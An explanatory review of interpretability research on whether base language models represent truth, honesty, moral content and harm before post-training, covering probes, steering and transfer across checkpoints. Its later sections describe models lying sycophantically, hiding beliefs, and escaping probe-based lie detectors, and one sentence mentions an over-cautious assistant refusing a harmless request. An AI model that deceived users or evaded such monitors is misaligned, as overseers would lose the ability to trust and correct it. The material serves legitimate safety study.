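# What alignment-relevant structure do language models have before post-training?

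## What is a base model, and how do researchers look for structure inside it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, software picks a token, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. Developers turn this network into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude in two broad stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model. During post-training, developers train the base model further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

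AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers in this field have found traces inside language models of several properties they care about: whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, and whether the character a model is voicing is malicious. Post-training could produce these traces, since developers use it to shape this kind of behaviour deliberately. They may also form earlier, because a base model has already learned to continue novels, court transcripts and forum quarrels, which is hard to do well without some way of telling a lie from a truth or a bully from a friend. Knowing which traces exist when pretraining ends and which ones post-training adds would help researchers judge the stage at which alignment work can do the most good.

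### The stages of training

OLMo-3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from code, and the rest from mathematical pages and a small amount of Wikipedia. The training objective is to predict the next token, with no explicit term for honesty or helpfulness. After each batch of text, the training procedure changes the model's weights (its billions of adjustable numbers) so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable.

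Midtraining uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. In this stage, OLMo-3 is trained on 100 billion tokens from smaller, better sources. These include synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer pairs, with about 8% of the mix being written-out reasoning and about 6% instruction data. A shorter run on long documents follows. Researchers usually call the model at the end of these stages the base model, so an OLMo-3 base model has already been trained on some assistant-like text.

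Post-training then proceeds in steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example conversations. The recipe for OLMo-3 Instruct, the ordinary chat version, uses 2,152,112 prompts for this step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The recipe uses 259,922 prompts for DPO, and in many of the pairs a 32-billion-parameter model writes the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can score the answers by checking the results.

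Base-model training took about 47 of the roughly 56 days needed to train the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. This is one reason to suspect that much of a finished model's internal structure forms before post-training, though training time alone doesn't establish that.

### Activations, directions and probes

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a model with seven or eight billion parameters, this list commonly has 4,096 entries, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many methods assume that a property such as truth corresponds to a direction in this space, with true statements lying further along it than false ones.

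The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave models short true and false statements, such as sentences placing a city in a country, and recorded the activation $h$ at the last token of the prompt. The truth direction $t$ is the difference of means:

$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

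Suppose an activation had two entries instead of 4,096, and that the average activation was (4, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The truth direction would then be the difference, (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1).

To classify a new statement whose activation is (3, 1), we multiply each entry by the matching entry of the direction and add the results: 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8. The true average scores 11 and the false average 1, so the halfway mark is 6. The new statement scores above 6, so we classify it as true. A probe is a classifier of this kind. Du and colleagues convert the score into a probability with $p = \sigma(h \cdot t)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Their formula puts the cut-off at zero, so in the toy example we first subtract the halfway mark: $\sigma(8 - 6) \approx 0.88$.

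The same direction also serves as a lever. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \lambda t$$

Adding (3, −1) to the average false statement, (1, 2), gives the average true statement, (4, 1). If the later layers use this direction, a model that was about to answer "false" should now answer "true". Ablation instead deletes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. The statement at (3, 1) becomes (0.6, 1.8), which scores zero, as does every other statement after ablation, so a probe on that direction can no longer separate true statements from false ones.

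Researchers choose how hard to push a model's activations, and this choice complicates comparisons between models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) measured each push as a fraction of the typical activation length in the model they were steering. Activation sizes vary substantially over pretraining, so without this correction the same raw push could be small relative to the activations at one point in training and large at another.

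To compare directions from two models, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose post-training turns the first toy model into a second one whose truth direction is (2, 1). Then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{3 \times 2 + (-1) \times 1}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{5}} = \frac{5}{7.07} \approx 0.71$$

which is an angle of 45 degrees. Both directions classify the statement at (3, 1) as true. They disagree about a statement at (2, 3): along (3, −1) it scores 3, below the halfway mark of 6, while along (2, 1) it scores 7, just above that line's halfway mark of 6.5. The comparison makes sense only because the second model started from the first one's weights and roughly keeps its axes. Between two models with separate random starts, the cosine would mean nothing.

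Intuition from two dimensions is misleading for small cosines, though. Two random lines on a flat page usually have a large absolute cosine, but in 4,096 dimensions almost every random pair is close to perpendicular, with a typical absolute cosine of $\sqrt{2/(\pi \times 4096)} \approx 0.012$. A cosine of 0.15 is therefore far above chance, even though the angle is still about 81 degrees.

The chance level for the cosine between two directions depends on how activations are spread. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.155 between a refusal-related direction in the OLMo-3 base model and its counterpart in the post-trained model. The chance level of 0.012 is too low because real activations do not spread evenly in all dimensions. Only 5% of random directions that match the actual spread exceed 0.070, and the measured value is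 about twice that. Noisy estimates can also lower a cosine, so Reblitz-Richardson computed each direction from separate halves of the prompts. The halves agreed at 0.99, so noise does not explain the low figure.

Unlike the methods above, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to choose a property in advance. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of many candidate directions, called features, under a penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any given token. Researchers then label each feature by inspecting the texts that activate it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that autoencoders trained on a base model typically work well on its post-trained version too, which suggests that many of the features carry over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several defects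 of the method: features that never activate, duplicates, features that split or absorb one another, and feature sets that change with the random seed. Failing to find a feature for a concept is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### What "already there" can mean

The claim that a base model "already has" some property can mean at least three things, and much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from confusing them.

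A property is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations, which is the easiest standard to meet. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which probes extracted significant information even from random features, and others in which a flexible probe memorised its training examples. Researchers usually check for this with a control task that has random labels, because a probe that also does well on that task is learning the answers by itself. Linear probes, which can only draw a flat boundary, tend to pass this check better than more flexible ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transformer's activations in principle preserve everything about the input, so a probe can only show that a property is easy to extract.

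A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the property the probe detects. In controlled synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered properties with high accuracy from networks whose task did not require them. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point, and a probe at a different layer or token might succeed.

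A property is *steerable* if pushing the model's activations along its direction changes the output in the expected way. This is causal evidence, because the output changes only if later layers respond to the direction. It doesn't show that the activations move along that direction in ordinary use. A strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb the text, so careful experiments include random directions as a control and check that the output stays coherent.

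A direction extracted early in pretraining can steer a later model even if it has a low cosine with the direction extracted later. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for character traits at 17 points in OLMo-3's pretraining. The earliest usable directions steered the finished assistant, although their cosine with the direction at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees). A low cosine alone is therefore not enough to establish that post-training built something new.

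A property is *expressed* if it shows in the model's behaviour without any intervention. This is hard to test in base models because their behaviour depends heavily on how the prompt is laid out. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave a small Qwen3 base model prompts in chat format, the model produced gibberish because it could not parse the special markers that separate the speakers. With plainer prompts, it produced usable text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of its RL-trained counterpart. So a behaviour that appears only after post-training may have been available earlier under a different prompt. But a rich enough prompt can also supply the behaviour itself. For example, one early experiment that Marks and colleagues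 cite used a prompt with fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, which gives a base model a lot of information about what to write next.

Transfer tests take a direction found at one stage of training and use it at the other. In *forward transfer*, researchers find a direction in the base model and use it to probe or steer the post-trained model. Success means that post-training preserved both the direction and the mechanisms that respond to it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the direction may have changed or the base model may have given a bad estimate of it. In *backward transfer*, researchers take a direction from the post-trained model and add it to the base model. If the base model then shows the behaviour, its later layers could already produce it, and it probably lacked whatever activates the direction. Backward transfer can succeed even when forward transfer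 fails, as Du and colleagues found for refusal.

### Why published checkpoints matter

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training. Some developers release only the finished assistant, and a researcher who has nothing else cannot tell when any part of it arose. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of their own model, has no public base version. A researcher who also has the base model can compare the model before and after post-training, but cannot tell whether SFT, DPO or RL caused a given change.

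OLMo-3 comes with intermediate checkpoints from every training stage, which is why Reblitz-Richardson used it to track moral representations across 25 states from early pretraining to the last RL step. Its training data is also public, so if a base model shows some assistant-like habit, researchers can check whether it came from midtraining. However, OLMo-3 models have only 7 or 32 billion parameters and follow one developer's recipe, so conclusions about much larger systems are extrapolations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did repeat their analysis on a second open model, Apertus-8B, with qualitatively similar results.

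### Selecting or building

Two opposing views of post-training predict different results from these tools. One is that post-training mostly selects from what already exists in the base model. A prominent version is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which pretraining yields a repertoire of characters and post-training elicits and refines one of them. If that is right, alignment-relevant directions should be decodable and steerable in the base model, and forward transfer should work. The other view, which Marks and colleagues reject, is that post-training builds new mechanisms, so that the assistant is, in their phrase, "learned from scratch". If so, directions in the base model should be missing or unrelated to those found after post-training, and forward transfer should fail.

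An earlier form of the selection view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with users. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) called the hypothesis at best an over-simplification, because task performance kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples.

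Vergara-Browne and colleagues have since given the vague word "superficial" a measurable definition. They measure how long a program one must add to a model's weights to reach a given score, counting any extra data, prompts or weight changes as part of the program. On grade-school mathematics, their best result with a randomly initialised 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 was 1.1%. With the pretrained weights they reached 67.6%, using a program of about 5 million bits, or some 600 kilobytes. With the post-trained weights, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored little better. So pretraining made good performance possible, and post-training shortened the program needed to reach it. Part of the effect may come from the benchmark's own training data, which was in the post-training mix, and skill at arithmetic is very different from honesty or malice.

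Recent work has repeatedly found cases where post-training does something between selecting an existing behaviour and building a new one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites one study in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for keeping track of entities, and another in which DPO left a pretrained ability intact but bypassed it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the components that retrieve an answer were almost unchanged, with average effects of 0.118 and 0.117 in the two versions, while post-training had amplified the components that carry a user's stated opinion. A test that looked only at the two models' answers could not have distinguished this amplification from selecting an existing behaviour or building a new one.

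## Does a base model represent truth, and is that the same as honesty?

A network that only predicts text might learn to tell true statements from false ones because accurate sentences tend to appear near other accurate sentences, and errors near other errors. Suppose half of all geography quizzes give only right answers and the other half give only wrong ones. A model that ignores whether the first answer was right can do no better than assign a 50% probability to the right answer to the second question. A model that checks the first answer can move this probability close to 100% or zero, so it predicts the text better.

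Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts in a few training steps. Over a longer period, it also learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, and its prediction error fell. Their experiments on pretrained language models supported the same account. The account doesn't depend on an assistant or a reward for accuracy, so if it is right, base models should have truth directions.

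### How researchers found truth directions

An early method needed no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, and searched for a direction that gives the two versions sensible probabilities of being true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "yes" version and $p^-$ the probability for the "no" version, the search minimises

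$$L = [p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rules out answering 0.5 to everything, because it is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Some of the six models tested had already been fine-tuned on question answering, so the most relevant result is for GPT-J, an ordinary base model. Across ten datasets, the method got 61.7% of questions right from GPT-J's activations, while the model's own answers were right 56.0% of the time after correcting for its bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 78.1%. GPT-J's activations therefore held a good deal of information about the right answer that its output did not show.

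*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found much cleaner evidence with simpler statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." It studied the base models LLaMA-2-7B, 13B and 70B. In the two larger models, probes fitted to number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also took a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements about Spanish words. This moved the model's true-or-false output 85% of the way to its output for true statements. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true statements moved the output 97% of the way to "false". In LLaMA-2-7B, however, activations for number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as the presence of the word "eighty".

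*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether a probe could have done this from the wording alone by training classifiers that see only short sequences of words. On the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish, the wording classifier scored 0.49, which is chance, while the probes on the 13B and 70B models both scored 0.97. The probes did worse when trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements. The 13B probe scored 0.07, so it called almost every true statement false, and the 70B probe scored 0.55.

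### The same direction before and after post-training

Du and colleagues tested whether post-training replaces the truth direction by comparing the Llama-3.1-8B base model with two models derived from it. One is an SFT model trained on Tulu 3, a public set of conversations, and the other is Meta's Instruct version. The two were trained separately, so the SFT model is not an intermediate stage of Instruct.

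The six test sets contain statements that place cities in countries (1,496 statements), translate Spanish words (354), say where inventors lived (406), classify animals (164), give the symbols of chemical elements (186) and report assorted scientific facts (561). For each test set, the researchers computed the direction from the other five, so the probe tested on element symbols, for example, had seen no statements about them. They used activations from layer 12, which an earlier experiment had shown to strongly influence the model's verdict.

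The table gives each probe's accuracy in per cent. An "own probe" uses a direction from the model being tested, and a "base probe" uses one from the base model.

| Test set | Base, own probe | SFT, own probe | SFT, base probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
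| Animals | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Elements | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On the Instruct model, the base probe is more accurate than the model's own probe on three sets and less accurate on three, averaging 93.2% against 92.7%. Surprisingly, the base probe is much more accurate on the Instruct model's city statements (95.9%) than on the base model's (81.1%). Post-training may have pushed true and false city statements further apart along the existing direction. Or it may just have shifted all the activations relative to the probe's fixed cut-off, which would raise accuracy without separating the two groups any better.

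In the steering test, Du and colleagues showed the model four statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, then a fifth without a label, and added or subtracted the direction in layers 8 to 12. They measured the effect as a fraction of the largest possible change. For example, if the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages −0.8 on false statements, it can rise by at most 1.8, to +1. If steering raises it to 0.82, a rise of 1.62, the effect is 1.62/1.8 = 0.90.

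| Test set | Base, own direction | SFT, own direction | SFT, base direction | Instruct, own direction | Instruct, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Elements | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
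| Facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction did at least as well as the native one in eleven of the twelve comparisons and was 0.03 behind in the other. Forward transfer, which failed for refusal, works about as well as it could here.

The researchers repeated both tests on Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its Instruct version. On the Instruct model, the base probe's accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below the native probe's to 4.7 points above, and the steering effects matched to within 0.02. They dropped the SFT version of Mistral because its probe results on these datasets were no better than guessing.

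To find where models store facts, Du and colleagues copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, and mapped where this changed the model's true-or-false answer. The maps for the Llama base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. Activations copied from a base model into its post-trained version almost always changed the answer too, but copies in the other direction often did not. Post-training apparently left the old representations usable and added some that do not work in the base model.

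### Is it really truth?

A probe can detect something that merely accompanies truth in its training statements. Negation is the classic test. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" contain the same closely associated words, but only the first is true. A probe that detects association will therefore classify plain statements correctly and negated ones incorrectly. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, observed this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was right about nearly all similar statements and wrong about nearly all negated ones. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds well.

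This weakens the transfer result somewhat. Poulis and colleagues found that, at layer 12, a direction that reverses under negation explains roughly a third of the truth-related variation, and one that does not reverse explains about as much. Du and colleagues took their Llama direction from layer 12, and none of their six test sets consists of negated statements. The direction that survived post-training could therefore be a blend of truth and association. Running the same transfer test on negated statements, at a later layer, would settle this with fairly little work. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

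Another rival explanation, close to association, is the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark gave good evidence against it. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, so probability and truth are negatively correlated (−0.63) for negated statements about cities. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true from false statements in datasets like this. Their steering results are less clear. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction for likely text still moved false statements 70% of the way to "true", perhaps because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements they steered. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence about what a direction represents than it appears to be.

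It is much harder to separate truth from what people commonly say. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot do it, because they deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, which nearly everyone who writes about them gets right. Results on fiction suggest that probes track what people commonly say. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and probes for each kind worked well on the others. Their fictional truths include the claim that Peter Pan can fly. Peter Pan doesn't exist, so a probe that classifies both this claim and a correct statement of water's boiling point as true is probably detecting something like "correct by the standards of the relevant texts".

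Those standards also shift with context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed sentences before a statement and measured how its truth score changed. They tested LLaMA-2 models and OLMo-7B, the latter with and without instruction tuning. If a picture shows children playing in water, the claim that the children are wet should become more credible, and the probes generally responded to such evidence. But irrelevant sentences often changed the score too. Shifting the model's representation of the first sentence along the truth direction changed the score of the second, which suggests that the model uses this direction to draw inferences.

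Finally, the direction separates true from false statements less well when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on single facts about cities transferred poorly to statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on these counting statements had an AUROC of 0.82, so truth was still partly readable there. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards.

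This evidence suggests that base models with around eight billion parameters or more represent whether a simple factual statement fits what reliable texts say, and that post-training preserves much of that representation. It does not show that they can recognise truth in general.

### Truth, belief and honesty

Truthfulness can mean three different things. A statement can be true, which depends only on the world. A model can treat the statement as true, which depends on its activations and how later layers use them. A speaker can assert what it believes, which is honesty. A speaker can be honest but wrong because its information is outdated, or say something true while trying to lie because its belief is mistaken.

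Truth directions are evidence that a base model represents whether statements are true, but a model can do this and still write false ones. Suppose a base model is continuing a court transcript. Earlier pages make it clear that the witness took the money, and a lawyer now asks whether he took it. The most likely next line is a denial, and the model can predict it better if it represents both that the witness took the money and that he will deny it. A truth probe might correctly mark the denial as false while the model writes it, even though the model is doing what pretraining taught it to do. Representing the facts more accurately could even help the model write more convincing lies for the witness.

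Burns and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question, expecting a model trained to imitate text to follow false statements with more false statements. This had little effect on most of their models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe on its activations held steady (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This shows that a model's answers can become less accurate even when a probe can still recover the correct ones from its activations. But UnifiedQA was fine-tuned to answer questions, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens in base models.

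The usual definition of a lie hardly applies to a base model. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) counts a statement as a lie when the model asserts something it believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. This definition works for an assistant, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) explicitly defines lies relative to the default assistant's beliefs. But a base model has no default speaker. It will deny climate change when it continues a conspiracy theorist's blog and affirm it when it continues a climate scientist's lecture, so we can only judge its honesty relative to the character it is voicing.

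Even after post-training, a model can play a character without adopting the character's factual beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, using 300 answers for each. The models stayed in character in 98% of answers about who they were. But false claims that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light, moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

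Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples produces broad bad behaviour, had a larger effect. It moved false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities 28% of the way towards true. Role-play fine-tuning also affected the probe scores, which for all 15 characters shifted in favour of false claims that the character would have believed over similar ones he would have rejected. These results suggest that playing a character mostly leaves the truth representation in place, but that some kinds of training can shift it.

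### Can probes detect lies?

If truth and honesty were the same thing inside a model, a good truth probe would also be a good lie detector. Researchers have extensively tested truth probes as lie detectors, mostly on post-trained models, and the probes detect lies poorly outside the conditions they were trained in.

The content of a statement cannot be enough to identify a lie. Liars' Bench collects lies and honest replies from four models. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing answers to hazardous questions that earlier tests showed they could answer. Al Zami and colleagues found that the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", was a lie in 78 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's replies and honest in 112. The benchmark's standard probe for this model scored an AUROC of 0.12 on the dataset, far worse than guessing. A similar probe at a middle layer was good at ranking lies above honest replies,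 but it flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's strict threshold.

They then built a direction from the difference between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

Other failures come from the probes' training data, where the true answer is usually also the one that follows the instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues separated the two. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the replies "(13)" and "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes they tested ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets higher. A probe trained on plain factual statements scored 0.07.

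The researchers also placed both true and false replies after a prompt that told the model to play a character such as a flat-earther. One earlier deception probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44 when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. But a new linear probe, whose training data included instructions to answer wrongly, scored 0.98 in the same test. This shows that the information was present in the model and that the older probes had failed to isolate it.

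Better training data helps most when a developer knows what kind of lie to expect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved AUROC by 0.108, while the best single probe for all types improved it by only 0.032. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested the harder case, in which a model has been trained to hide a belief. Detectors improved with model capability across 31 models that were prompted to lie. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that the researchers had verified. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, though partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

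Only one of these studies, by Ying and colleagues, compares the relation between truth and lying in base and chat models. They collected cases of sycophantic lying, in which a model gives one answer to a science question when asked neutrally but switches to the answer favoured by a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same drop only when the researchers constrained the probes more tightly, so its size depends on the method.

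This fits the finding in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that the average effect of the ten strongest opinion-carrying components more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. Post-training seems to change how the model represents giving way to a user, but not how it represents plain facts. A developer could probably fit a probe for factual statements on the base model and keep using it on the assistant. Detecting flattery would take a new probe trained on examples of flattery. When Ying and colleagues included such examples in training alongside the other kinds of truth, a single linear probe did well on all of them.

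## Can a base model tell harmful from harmless, and right from wrong?

A story continues differently if a woman betrays her friend than if she greets her, so moral representations could form in pretraining for much the same reason as truth directions. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) found an early sign of this in BERT, a language model without any assistant training. BERT's scores for phrases reflected human-like moral norms, although nobody had trained it to judge right and wrong.

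Moral content, harm and refusal are easy to confuse. A passage has moral content if it concerns right or wrong conduct. A request is harmful if answering it would help someone do damage. Refusal is the model declining to answer. A request to summarise a story about a betrayal has moral content but is harmless, and an over-cautious assistant might still refuse it.

### Moral content in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson searched OLMo-3-7B for moral content using three datasets of moral and neutral passages. Moral Stories contrasts actions, such as a driver stopping to help a fallen cyclist or waiting for a traffic light. In Understanding Fables, a dog might lose its bone by greedily snapping at its reflection, or it might trot home. ETHICS has everyday statements, such as one about telling an interviewer the truth when a lie would have won the job. For each dataset, the difference between the model's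 mean activations on moral and neutral passages gives one direction. The three directions are related but clearly different, and span a three-dimensional moral subspace.

Reblitz-Richardson compared this subspace at 25 points in training with the version at the end of pretraining. The cosine was already 0.869 at step 1,000 and rose to 0.999 as pretraining continued. SFT then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757. This was more than the change from step 1,000 to the end of pretraining, which was about 30 degrees. The cosine stayed there through DPO and remained between 0.757 and 0.759 throughout RL. Despite the rotation, moral content was just as easy to decode after post-training.

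A linear probe using a broader set of features than the three-dimensional subspace separated moral from neutral passages with 100% accuracy at every state, so a simple classifier can always find the information and post-training doesn't erase it. But this is weak evidence of moral understanding because the test is so easy. The model already does as well as the finished assistant at step 1,000, less than 0.1% of the way through its roughly 1.4 million pretraining steps, so the test can't measure anything the model learns later. The labels also mark only whether a passage has moral content. The helpful driver and the greedy dog both count as moral, so a probe can score 100% without separating right from wrong.

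### Could wording alone explain it?

Moral passages contain more words like "betrayed" than neutral ones do, and a probe might detect only those words. In OLMo-3, probes transferred between datasets with an AUROC of about 1.0, so they do not depend on the quirks of one dataset. The moral direction was also about as accurate on paraphrases of the Moral Stories passages (67.7%) as on the originals (66.7%), so it does not depend on memorised text. But a paraphrase of a betrayal still contains words about betrayal, so a detector of moral vocabulary could produce both results.

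An earlier paper by the same author, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), tested the vocabulary explanation directly on OLMo-2 1B, a smaller base model. The standard test uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A classifier using only word counts scored 86%, so we can learn little about the model from a high probe score on this test.

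Reblitz-Richardson then wrote 200 harder pairs in which the moral difference depends on how the words combine. For example, a woman lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him, and a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner or a guilty one. The four kinds of pair vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. A probe trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth was right 84.8% of the time. The word-count classifier was right only 59.8% of the time, because the four kinds share almost none of the words that matter.

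This more demanding form of moral representation took longer to develop. Accuracy on the held-out kind of pair started near chance, reached 78% by step 5,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. Reblitz-Richardson had not yet run the harder test on OLMo-3-7B, so the best control for wording and the 25-state history come from different models.

The harder test doesn't rule out that the probe detects pleasantness rather than morality. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are more pleasant words than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", so a pleasantness probe could also transfer between the four kinds of pair. A similar doubt applies to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), in which Reblitz-Richardson fitted separate probes in OLMo base models for six kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The six probe directions had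 an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. A single detector of moral words would have given cosines near 1, so these models distinguish several kinds of moral concern, but they also represent something the six have in common. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this common part could be emotional charge.

### Harmful requests in base models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests directly whether base models represent harm. It trains probes on four base models with XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Each probe is tested only on types of prompts that were absent from its training data.

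Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models derived from the same base: the developer's chat version and a "distilled" version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples produced with its R1 reasoning model. The table gives the AUROC of the base model's probe on each model and, in brackets, the angle by which the harm direction had turned.

| Base model | On the base model | On the distilled version | On the chat version |
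|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (34.9°) | 0.872 (33.6°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35.1°) | 0.925 (24.2°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31.2°) | 0.926 (17.4°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (30.5°) | 0.938 (17.1°) |

The best classifier that saw only the text scored 0.728, so the probes detect more than alarming words. They also transferred with almost no loss, although the harm direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. This is possible because the prompts barely differ along some directions, and the harm direction can turn towards one of these and still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

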